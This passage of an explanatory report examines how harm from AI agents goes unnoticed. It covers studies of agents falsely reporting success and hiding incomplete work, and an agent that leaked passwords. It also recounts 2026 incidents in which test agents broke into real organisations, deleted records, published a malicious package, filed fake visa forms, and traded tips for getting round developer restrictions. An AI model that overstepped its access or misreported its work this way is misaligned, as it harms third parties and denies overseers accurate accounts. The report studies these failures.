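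Consumer Reports thinks the definition of notice gives companies a way to avoid reporting crashes. It cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the collection process to send crash data. It learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of one in Philadelphia from a call by federal investigators a month later. The deadline for reporting each death could start only when Ford learned of it. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to monitor its cars to have a duty to find their crashes.

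NHTSA kept the definition and pointed out that it already includes information from any source. That does not answer the objection, because in the Ford cases no information had reached the company. Robotaxi operators are less likely to have this problem, since they run their own fleets and watch them constantly. A company whose AI agents work unobserved is much closer to Ford's position. If the order's current five-day deadline had applied to the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, the report would have been due on 3 October, 77 days after the event.

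### What falls outside the order

The order does not require operators to report a robotaxi that breaks a traffic law without hitting anything. Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to The Straits Times. Waymo says its cars' drives into closed freeway lanes also involved no collisions. Details of those drives became public through recall reports, which manufacturers must file under a separate duty to disclose safety defects.

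Emergency scenes are a third example. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. Much of this can happen without a collision, and NHTSA had to identify the pattern from evidence other than crash reports.

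Some of those who commented on the renewal wanted companies to report near misses as well, but NHTSA declined because of the burden. Near misses are also hard to define, because someone, usually the operator, would have to decide how close a car must come to a child before the event counts. Passing a stopped school bus is nearly as definite an event as a crash, but the company may not know that it has happened. Sensors register an impact even when the software misreads the scene, while a violation caused by the misreading may not register at all. After the remote worker's wrong answer in Austin, the company's own records would have shown a car correctly driving past an ordinary bus.

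### Reading the counts

NHTSA's first release of the data listed 130 crashes of automated driving systems. Of these, 62 involved Waymo, 34 the shuttle operator Transdev and 23 Cruise, according to WHDH's *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts*. By June 2025 the total had reached 1,493 separate crashes with the system engaged, according to *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation by NHTSA staff with the caveat that it makes "no safety claims".

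Later totals vary by source. By September 2026, the tracker in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records* had matched 2,686 federal reports to the fleets it follows. To estimate paperwork, NHTSA forecasts about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, 2,810 on the five-day track and 2,615 on the monthly one, plus 3,704 for Level 2. These forecasts are not counts of crashes that have happened.

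NHTSA warns that its data has several limitations. One crash can appear more than once when companies hold different information about it, and some companies have confused automated driving with Level 2 assistance. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, simply because it learns of more. NHTSA says readers should not assume the reports are statistically representative of all crashes.

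Changes to the order also affect the totals. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gives 69 reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October. The 2024 crashes were all reported under the old rule, which included the smallest scrapes, and the 2026 crashes were all reported under the new one. Without the change, the increase since 2024 would probably look larger. A reported crash also doesn't imply that the robotaxi made a mistake. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026, and more than 80% of the 186 caused no apparent injury.

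The most important number missing from the database is mileage. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the database can't be used to tell whether Waymo, with 62 crashes, was safer than Transdev, with 34. In 2026, commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage. It refused, saying that the order is an early-warning tool for defects and was never meant to produce scorecards, and that it could ask for mileage when it investigates. The carmakers' alliance complained that the counts lack this context, but none of the changes it recommended would have supplied it. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate a crash rate for its cars, but the public has only crash counts for operators that don't publish theirs.

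## Why an AI agent's error can go unnoticed

A robotaxi company can usually count its crashes, because the car's sensors register an impact and the other people involved can complain. An AI agent's mistake is more often in data, such as a wrong number, a missing file, or a password in the wrong place, and it can look like ordinary work to everyone who handles it.

### A wrong account number

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to maintain its supplier ledger, which lists the firms it buys from and the bank accounts it pays. A packaging supplier writes to say that it has changed banks. The agent enters a different supplier's account number and reports that it has updated the record.

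Many banking systems build check digits into account numbers, so software rejects most typing errors. This number passes the check because it is a real account number that belongs to someone else. A clerk could catch the error the same day by comparing the record with the supplier's letter, or by phoning the supplier, as careful firms do to guard against fraud. But a clerk who reads only the agent's message has no reason to do either.

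On day 30 the manufacturer pays an invoice for $4,200. Its payment software checks the goods and prices on the invoice against the order and the delivery note, but it doesn't check the bank details. The bank could catch the error by comparing the supplier's name with the name on the account, but not every payment system does this, and a hurried employee can click past a warning.

At the end of the month, the accounts department reconciles the ledger with the bank statement. Both show $4,200 leaving on the same day, so the books balance. Reconciliation can catch a payment that went out twice or never went out, but not this mistake, because the bank made the payment as the ledger recorded it. Comparing the ledger with the supplier's own statement would expose the mistake, since the supplier would still list the invoice as unpaid.

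Around day 45 the supplier sends a reminder. An employee looks up the invoice, sees that it is marked as paid in the ledger, and tells the supplier so. Nobody discovers the error until someone compares the account number on the payment with the supplier's real one, perhaps on day 60, unless the firm that received the money reports it sooner. That firm might instead assume that the payment settles one of its own invoices.

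The packaging supplier is unusually well placed to notice the agent's error because it knows how much the manufacturer owes it and by when. If the agent had instead misdirected a refund that a customer didn't know she was due, nobody would have sent a reminder.

### Errors that look like correct work

The wrong bank detail went unnoticed partly because a wrong account number looks just like a right one. Agents are also worse at spotting errors of this kind than explicit ones. In the tests in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents reported a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials where a software tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of 374 trials where it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the 58.8% overstates how well the agents spotted wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly.

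People also have difficulty noticing an agent's errors when nothing visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that the automatic checks missed, or code that visibly failed those checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and many were highly confident when they missed them. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person admitted to not looking through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". That habit saves time, but it only catches errors that cause a visible failure.

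The closest experiment to the ledger example is in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), from Microsoft Research. It gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including a non-profit's accounting ledger, and asked for edits that could be undone. A model might split the ledger into one file per type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is damage. The experiment ran ten such pairs of edits in a row and measured how much of the document was preserved, with a separate scoring method for each field. In a recipe, for instance, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting it as 0.2 kg does not.

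After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. The average loss across all 19 models was about half. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while most of the damage from the strongest models was content that remained but was wrong. This is harder to spot, because a reader may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but one with altered entries still looks complete. The damage also came in bursts, with about 80% of it occurring in rounds where the score fell by at least ten points, so a user who finds the first few edits perfect learns little about the next one.

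These results don't carry over directly to ordinary office work. Few people would run 20 edits on a whole document without looking at it, and in Python code 17 of the 19 models preserved everything. Models are also improving quickly. GPT 4o scored 14.7% and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%, so the newest models probably do better still. But the four models that Laban and colleagues tested with basic tools for editing files and running code did slightly worse than without them.

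Sometimes a model turns an obvious error into something that reads well. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines failures in a personal assistant system that Wu runs, with about 40 scheduled jobs. In one case, a logging bug saved a web error page where the model expected news. The model then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened and sent it out as a routine digest, whereas an error message would have alerted the user to the fault.

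### The agent's own report of success

Developers who give an agent a long task rarely follow each step, so they depend on the agent's final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

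Many of these claims accompany real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the old version. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged, Yang and colleagues found that 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes a similar complaint from a user whose agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had left one unfinished.

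*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model ran 20 times on each of five tasks, except for one model that refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents failed to cover at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap.

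The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew there was more to check. These rates may not apply elsewhere, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading after simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

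Customer service has the same problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents from eight model families handled requests from airline, retail and telecom customers. An agent might say that it had refunded $686 to the customer's card when the database contained no refund. In the airline and retail tests, nearly half of the failures ended with such a false claim. In the telecom tests, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. Telecom was the only setting with such a check, and it produced 15 false claims, so Advani treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible and fits the ledger example, where the supplier's own records eventually expose the error.

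A second AI system reading the conversation may not help much to catch the error. Advani asked five models to judge whether the agent had succeeded and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The models gave credit for confident wording, which also reassures customers.

### Victims who never dealt with the agent

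The people an AI agent harms may not know it exists, while its user can at least read its report. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that developers asked agents for visual proof that a change to a screen worked. GitHub, the code-hosting service, accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser. The agents worked from a command line, so some posted the images publicly instead.

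At one manufacturer, the images showed a utility company's billing records. The developer had the proof they wanted, and the utility company, which had no part in the exchange, did not notice the leak. The manufacturer's security team also missed it, because the agent ran on an employee's laptop and posted to the employee's personal account. The images were still online when researchers from Glow Labs found them and contacted the manufacturer. All of the agents involved had done what their users wanted, so a user's satisfaction was not evidence that no one had been harmed.

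Even victims who know about a loss may not pursue it if it is small, as with the agent that takes one dollar from each of 10,000 customers. If the money goes to the company that runs the agent, the company has slightly more income than expected, and people tend to investigate a surplus less eagerly than a shortfall. One persistent customer could still expose the pattern, but only if the person handling the complaint asks how many others lost a dollar, rather than issuing a quick refund and closing the case.

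The experiments on agents don't test this mechanism. They compare each task with a correct answer, and no victim has to decide whether complaining is worth the trouble. Measuring how many people would complain about a given loss would require data on the customers of real businesses.

### Faults that surface later

An error becomes harder to trace when its effect passes through several systems. For example, a wrong account number in a supplier ledger can lead the bank to send a payment to the wrong account, and the error may surface only when the supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. Somebody looking only at the invoice would find nothing wrong. Chains of agents can also pass on mistakes. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs by seven agent frameworks on security-related programming tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures. Security measures that an agent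 left out at one stage stayed missing in later ones.

In Wu's system, failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. The longest-lasting ones arose where components connected, for example between the code and the machine it ran on, and no test covered those connections. Wu had 4,286 automated tests and hundreds of other checks, but these kept passing during most of the 22 incidents. A person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the incidents. The study covers one system, whose owner analysed its failures himself with help from an AI model, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

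Other faults do nothing until something triggers them. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a developer wanted a database to have the same indexes, which speed up searches, whenever it created, rebuilt or recovered a table. The agent's code passed two tests on the indexes, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But the code skipped tables that already had a certain kind of key. A company could run the code for a year before recovering such a table, and the only symptom might be slow searches.

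Code review is supposed to find these defects while they are dormant, but people do not always do it. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that between 43.1% and 56.2% of agent contributions that changed both a program and its deployment set-up were merged without human review. The changes that people did review waited between 15.6 and 49.8 hours. Project owners approving their own agents' work could partly explain the missing reviews, but even among outside contributors without special privileges, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower when the author was an agent. Some of the changes also altered the automatic checks, so passing those checks proves little.

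Code review can also miss an agent's error. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) notes that a vulnerability missed at review can persist for years. The flaw may depend on existing code outside the change, so a reviewer can read every changed line and still miss it. A developer's acceptance of a change is therefore weak evidence of its quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that agents whose fixes developers accepted faster and more often did not consistently write better code.

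None of this shows that agents write more dangerous code than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code from five agents with human code and found no class of security weakness that was more common in the agents' combined work. Passwords written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agent contributions and 2.2% of human ones. Human code has always contained dormant defects, and agents add to the problem mainly by producing more code than anyone has time to read.

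### Ten sessions with the passwords

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that involved several of these mechanisms, which the security company NordLayer uncovered. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file that held the access token it needed. The file also held live passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

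The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside AI service. When it later found that a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, it retrieved every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords. It only then told the engineer, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and recommended replacing the secrets.

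The engineer had asked for a code review, and reading the file did not interfere with it. Many such assistants send text to an outside service, so the transmissions would not have looked unusual. The passwords still worked afterwards, and a leaked password does no damage until somebody uses it. If an intruder had used one months later, investigators would have been examining a break-in to the human resources system, with little reason to suspect a code review. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika added that agents don't retain rules from one session to the next, so a warning in the first session might not have prevented the same error in the other nine.

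TechRadar reports no misuse of the passwords. The account comes from NordLayer, which has a commercial reason to publicise the case because its AI Scout tool observed the session. It is also debatable whether the case counts as harm, since the outside service may have handled the data properly. But the company whose passwords were exposed could not have known to change them until somebody told it.

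Another exposure involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could save passwords in a settings file when a user told it not to ask again before running a command. The security firm Apiiro found 1,122 such files containing real secrets in public code repositories, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Anthropic's Boris Cherny replied that the software tells GitHub's version control to ignore the file, so people must have published it by hand. Even if so, a developer who published the file without opening it would not have known what it contained.

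### The share of harm that stays silent

Some agent errors, such as deleting the database behind a busy online shop, are obvious because the harm is severe and concentrated and soon follows the error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, too, a failed check usually made people look properly.

No study can show what share of the harm from AI agents is silent. Wu's collection contains only failures that were silent at first and were discovered later. He treated obvious crashes as routine and wrote no reports on them, so his data can't be used to calculate that share. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real coding sessions but counts a problem only where the developer objected, so it omits errors the developer never noticed.

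Advani's tests come closest to an answer. Of 1,730 failed conversations, the agent falsely claimed success in 36% and admitted failure in 44%, and the other 20% were ambiguous. But the customers were simulated and lost nothing, and each failure counted equally. A deleted database might do more harm than a thousand missing refunds, so even an accurate share of failures would not measure the share of harm. The difference between 3% in telecom and nearly half in retail also suggests that any overall figure would depend heavily on which jobs people give to agents.

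A better study would check a random sample of agents' work against independent records, then ask the people affected what they had already noticed. Yang and colleagues did the first part with their 435 reports, but their 37% doesn't measure how many developers had spotted the false claims themselves. The answer would also depend on when the researchers asked. For example, the manufacturer's misdirected $4,200 would count as silent harm on day 40 but as an ordinary complaint on day 60.

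## Known AI agent incidents: who found them and how long it took

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments disclosed incidents in which AI agents had entered systems or sent messages without permission. In most of them, the affected organisation noticed nothing, and the developer found out weeks or months later by reading its own records. The main exception is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the company noticed within days.

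### Hugging Face raised the alarm itself

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face detected it and told the public on 16 July, five days after it began, though it could see only the effects. OpenAI had a full record of what its agents had done but did not work out until 20 July that they were probably responsible.

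Hugging Face had some advantages in detecting the attack. It is a technology company with its own production systems to protect, and the attack was large. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had taken part. But the number of agents can't fully explain the detection, because thousands of agent accounts had written on a German wiki that spring and the site's only maintainer mistook their messages for spam.

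### Anthropic's search of its test records

OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a machine on an exercise network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the exercises should have had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built them, left them connected. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and searched 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

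In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside machines. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

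Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had spoken to two of them, and neither had noticed the activity. The post also says that all the affected organisations missed the activity, but Anthropic could only know this about the two it had spoken to.

PyPI, the public registry that distributed the malicious package, automatically removed it after about an hour. The removal protected later users, but Anthropic still learned of the package from its own transcripts, and then told the PyPI team.

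Anthropic took about a day to find incidents that had been in its records for up to three months. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic had already acknowledged in a July post that it would have found the problem sooner if it had monitored the tests as they ran or read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

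In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that its July review had overlooked. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts in July because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic disclosed the fourth in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

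Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The early account let the victims start repairs in July, but it was wrong about both the number of incidents and their cause.

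### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also began an extensive review of "misaligned model activity", a company spokesperson told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The review found activity on several Australian government websites. One agent, while researching medical spending, had entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme.

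The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the event to 18 June. According to government emails, it happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

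Those emails, part of nearly 100 pages of correspondence that a minister tabled in parliament in November, give this incident the most detailed timeline in the group, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first read the message the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox.

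The agency's technical staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, took the portal offline that evening and rated the impact as low. The responsible minister's advisers heard about it on 17 September and the prime minister's office on 19 September. Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported it on the morning of 24 September, Australian time.

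Of the 97 days between the event and the announcement, up to 54 passed before anyone recognised the intrusion. For at least 29 more, OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not. For the last 14, the government had the email but the public had not been told. Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" is strongest for the middle period, because OpenAI could have sent the same email in August. But the agency had its own reasons for wanting to control the timing of the announcement. Its chief information security officer wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent.

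Services Australia also had its own logs, which its security team searched after the warning to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. Before the warning, the agency had no particular reason to examine one visit to a little-known statistics site. It therefore did not notice the event either, although it held better evidence than the Philadelphia police, who had only an anonymous message.

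Failed attempts can leave even less for a victim to notice. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites as "entirely normal", but according to the timeline from the tabled documents, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A failed attempt takes no data and causes no damage, so the institute would have had to recognise it from the requests alone.

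### Visa forms and Indian companies

Anthropic's later search for milder behaviour, which turned up the Philadelphia tip, also found that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. The department never processed them because all 20 were incomplete, according to a spokesman quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The White House said Anthropic discovered this group of incidents in late September. The company contacted officials about the visa forms on 8 October, and the news became public the next day.

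Press accounts disagree about when the model sent the forms. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, reports 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report that draws on other outlets, dates them to May and August 2026. If PJ Media is right, 19 false applications to a government department went unrecognised for more than a year; if HuffPost is right, they went unrecognised for two months at most. PJ Media's dates are probably more reliable because they are attributed to an official, but the question remains open.

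In another case from Anthropic's October report, Mythos 5 pulled data from a state agency's website without paying the required fee, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. An agency would have difficulty noticing this from its accounts, since an unpaid visit leaves no payment record. Engadget also notes that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

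On 15 October, India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued an advisory about AI agents that had reached Indian organisations' live systems during research and testing. The agents had accessed business records, some containing personal data or confidential material. The Indian Express reports that none of the affected organisations had detected the access. In every case, the developers had found it during internal reviews and voluntarily told CERT-In.

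CERT-In did not name the victims or the developers. A senior official told the newspaper that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, that one victim was an IT services firm in Noida, and that another enterprise had left passwords exposed. The official also said the companies had alerted the government in time to limit the damage. Without dates for the events, outsiders cannot check whether the alert came in time.

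CERT-In's advisory describes only cases that developers had reported, so the fact that developers found all of them is weak evidence about who discovers incidents. The advisory would omit any case in which an Indian company caught an agent by itself and quietly repaired the damage. The more informative finding is that no victim noticed before the developer did, though every victim had an opportunity to.

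### Strangers on a German wiki

Independent researchers found one case that OpenAI had known about and not published. DseWiki, a roughly 25-year-old German site for programmers, had received about ten edits in the previous two decades, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. Automated accounts began filling it with pages on 11 May 2026. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, relaying a Reuters investigation, puts the total at more than 15,000 edits. The agents used the site to leave one another answers to test questions and advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions.

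The site's administrator noticed the pages in June and started deleting them. For five days he removed about 100 a day while the agents added about 400. The agents also replaced the front page with their own links, and he restored it nine times. The activity stopped on 22 June. The administrator saw the pages soon enough but did not know that they came from a leading AI company's experiments, so NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki. And A Hack That Went Undetected* is only half right in claiming that nobody noticed for a long time.

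About half of the usernames on the pages seemed to refer to OpenAI, including "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody can choose a username. Server logs tied much of the traffic to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. It took people who were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity to put these clues together. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen came across the wiki in late August and published their findings on 4 September, 116 days after the first pages appeared.

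OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" a day later. According to the Reuters account, its officials had learned of it weeks earlier, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the company had stayed quiet for weeks. OpenAI said it considered the episode a kind of misalignment it had described before, in which models act against their developer's intentions, rather than a security breach that called for urgent disclosure. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

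OpenAI's distinction has some merit, because the wiki held no confidential data. But someone spent days cleaning up after OpenAI's agents without knowing whom to complain to. A short email from the company would have told him, and none of the published accounts mentions one.

### Who found what

The table gives the dates, with the oldest events first. Dates for the Medicare case are in Australian time.

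| Case | Event | Discovery | Discoverer | Notice to victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026, or May and August 2026 | late September 2026 | Anthropic | 8 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic's fourth test breach | January 2026 | August | Anthropic | by the time of publication | September |
| Anthropic's first three test breaches | from April 2026 | 24 July | Anthropic | 27 July for the two it could reach | 30 July |
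| German wiki | 11 May to 22 June 2026 | June as spam, late August as AI agents | the administrator, then independent researchers; OpenAI knew weeks before publication | none reported | 4 September |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | by 12 August | OpenAI | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | by 16 July | Hugging Face | not needed | 16 July |
| Indian organisations | not published | not published | the AI developers | not published | 15 October |

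Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that recognised an attack by AI agents before a developer or a researcher did. Some of the other organisations noticed nothing, as far as anyone has reported. Others treated what the agent sent as ordinary junk, as the Philadelphia police's spam filter did. The State Department left incomplete applications unprocessed, PyPI removed a malicious package and the wiki's administrator deleted spam. These responses limited the harm, but none required anyone to ask where the material came from.

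Once developers knew about an incident, they varied widely in how fast they told the victims. Anthropic took three days in July and nine days in the Philadelphia tip case, while OpenAI took at least 29 days in the Medicare portal case. Severity alone doesn't explain the difference, because entering a government server is more serious than sending a false tip. OpenAI was sorting through billions of runs at the time, which may explain part of the delay.

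Most of the discoveries in the table trace back to Hugging Face, which noticed that it had been broken into and said so publicly. Its alarm led OpenAI to identify its agents, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to open its transcripts two days later. OpenAI's search after the attack found the Medicare intrusion, and Anthropic's widening search found the January break-in, the false tip and the visa forms. If Hugging Face had kept the break-in to itself, the developers might have looked later or less thoroughly, though nobody can know by how much.

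The disclosures cluster between July and October 2026 mostly because of when the companies searched. The events go back to at least January 2026, and perhaps to August 2025, so the cluster doesn't show that agents suddenly began to misbehave that summer. For the same reason, the detection delays are a poor measure of how hard the incidents were to find. Once people had a reason to look, they found Anthropic's first three incidents in a day.

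The only developers named in the table are OpenAI and Anthropic. Both announced large reviews of their records, and Anthropic urged other laboratories to do the same. A company that has never searched its records has nothing to disclose, so a developer's absence from the table is not evidence that its agents behaved better. Publishing the results of a search also puts a company at a disadvantage to rivals that stay quiet.

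### Manifold's ledger

The largest collection of such cases with published delays is Manifold Security's ledger of publicly reported incidents. It contained 59 incidents by 30 October 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026, and the median time from the agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days.

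Manifold includes incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operator did not intend, ranging from agents escaping a test environment to attacks on the software that other companies install. It excludes attacks by criminals who deliberately use AI, because they intend the harm. An incident must also have become public to be counted. Incidents that nobody has yet found or disclosed are missing, and including them would tend to lengthen the median.

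The median also depends on how Manifold divides up events. Anthropic's July post describes three incidents across six test runs, so the same delay could count once for the post, three times for the incidents or six times for the runs. Because a few companies published many cases at once, a handful of publication dates probably influence the median heavily.

Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that monitors AI agents on company computers and flags unusual behaviour. When Manifold (2026) announced an $8 million funding round in March, it argued that existing security tools provide "almost no effective controls or visibility" over coding agents. A ledger full of late discoveries supports that sales pitch. The firm's interest could affect which events it counts as harmful, or which action it treats as the first when an incident unfolded over weeks. It can't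 easily affect the publication dates, which anyone can look up. Seventy days is also not extreme next to the cases above. The Medicare intrusion took 97 days to become public, the wiki 116, and the earliest of Anthropic's first three breaches between 91 and 120.

Only 24% of the disclosures in the ledger fully explained the root cause, and only 12% identified the exact model and version. Manifold found that 92% of what it calls core details about an agent's set-up, such as its instructions and reasoning settings, were not fully disclosed. Here too Manifold chose which details to count, and a company may have good reasons to withhold some of them, such as protecting a victim whose systems are still exposed. But another laboratory would need to know which model was involved and what instructions it had to learn whether its own agents might do the same thing.

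Practitioners disagree more about the remedy than about the delay. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", though he accepted that the right interval depends on the type of incident and how long repairs take. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, would often notify affected users before telling the public. Notifying users first would not have slowed Anthropic in July, when notice and publication were three days apart.

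### Ordinary deployments

Nearly all the cases in the table occurred during testing, training or research inside AI companies. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the company had told its models to attack a target and had switched off safeguards that it applies to its released products. Anthropic thinks, probably correctly, that such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. A count of test incidents may therefore exaggerate how often a customer's agent breaks into somebody else's computer. It also provides almost no evidence about quieter errors, such as a wrong account number in a ledger.

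But errors were easier to find in the tests, because the developer had chosen the tasks, kept the transcripts and could search hundreds of millions of them at once. When a bookkeeper or a hospital uses an agent, the records may be divided between the customer, the software supplier and the model's developer, if anyone keeps them. The developer may also have promised not to read them. An error that took a developer three months to notice in its own tests could go unnoticed for longer in a small business where nobody is assigned to look for errors.

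A survey by the security vendor Trellix seems to contradict this. It covered 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. In the past year, 95% of these companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident, meaning one caused by a person or program with legitimate access. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that respondents said it took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond.

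Manifold's 70 days measures the time until the public is told, while Trellix's seven hours is how soon companies said they notice an incident. Trellix's respondents could only estimate times for incidents they had eventually detected. Their answers also cover all insider incidents, of which an average of 28% involved AI systems, 43% careless employees, and 29% deliberate abuse by employees. If a company quickly catches a salesman copying its customer list, that lowers the average without showing how fast it would catch an agent.

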